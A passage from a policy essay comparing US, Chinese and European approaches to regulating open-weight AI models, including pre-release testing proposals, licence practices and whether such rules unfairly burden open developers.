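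Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable US federal framework for open-weight models in mid-2025. President Trump had rescinded his predecessor's order setting safety standards and reporting duties for advanced AI. That September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a federal testing programme before release. A compulsory programme would stop American developers from gaining an advantage by skipping tests. Examiners would learn little about uncensored derivatives unless they also tested modified versions.

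China's 2023 rules for generative AI services cover both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that the rules focused on issues such as content control and intellectual property. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, has since addressed open models in its AI Safety Governance Framework. Tse and colleagues report that the committee wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell downloaders about the risks and their security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses.

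This advice is meant for people who don't know the rules, but DeepSeek's current licence has no use restrictions, and Alibaba leaves its use policy for Qwen out of the model cards. The framework only makes recommendations, so neither company has to change its practice.

### Whether the rules favour closed developers

Open developers can object that some of these rules assume powers they don't have. A university that publishes weights can't monitor or suspend users as a closed provider can, yet it may face the same duty to correct misuse or revoke a licence. If the legal risk becomes too great, small developers may stop publishing models, leaving customers more dependent on a few large companies.

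Tse and colleagues respond partly by limiting their framework to the most capable models, to avoid burdening everyone else. They want more of the checking to happen before an open release, because nobody can reverse one. They add that help from outside testers may justify raising the thresholds over time.

In Europe, the exemption means many open developers have less paperwork than closed ones. The Commission also scaled its test for modifiers to the size of the original training run, partly to avoid discouraging people from adapting small models.

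The objection is fairly weak against tests before release. Open developers must also test modified versions of their models, but simple attacks cost little to run. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss were far more demanding, and a university could not easily repeat them. The objection is stronger against duties that continue after release. The European ban partly allows for this by not holding providers responsible for images that people can make only after significant technical modification. California's duty to revoke a licence is harder to defend for open models.
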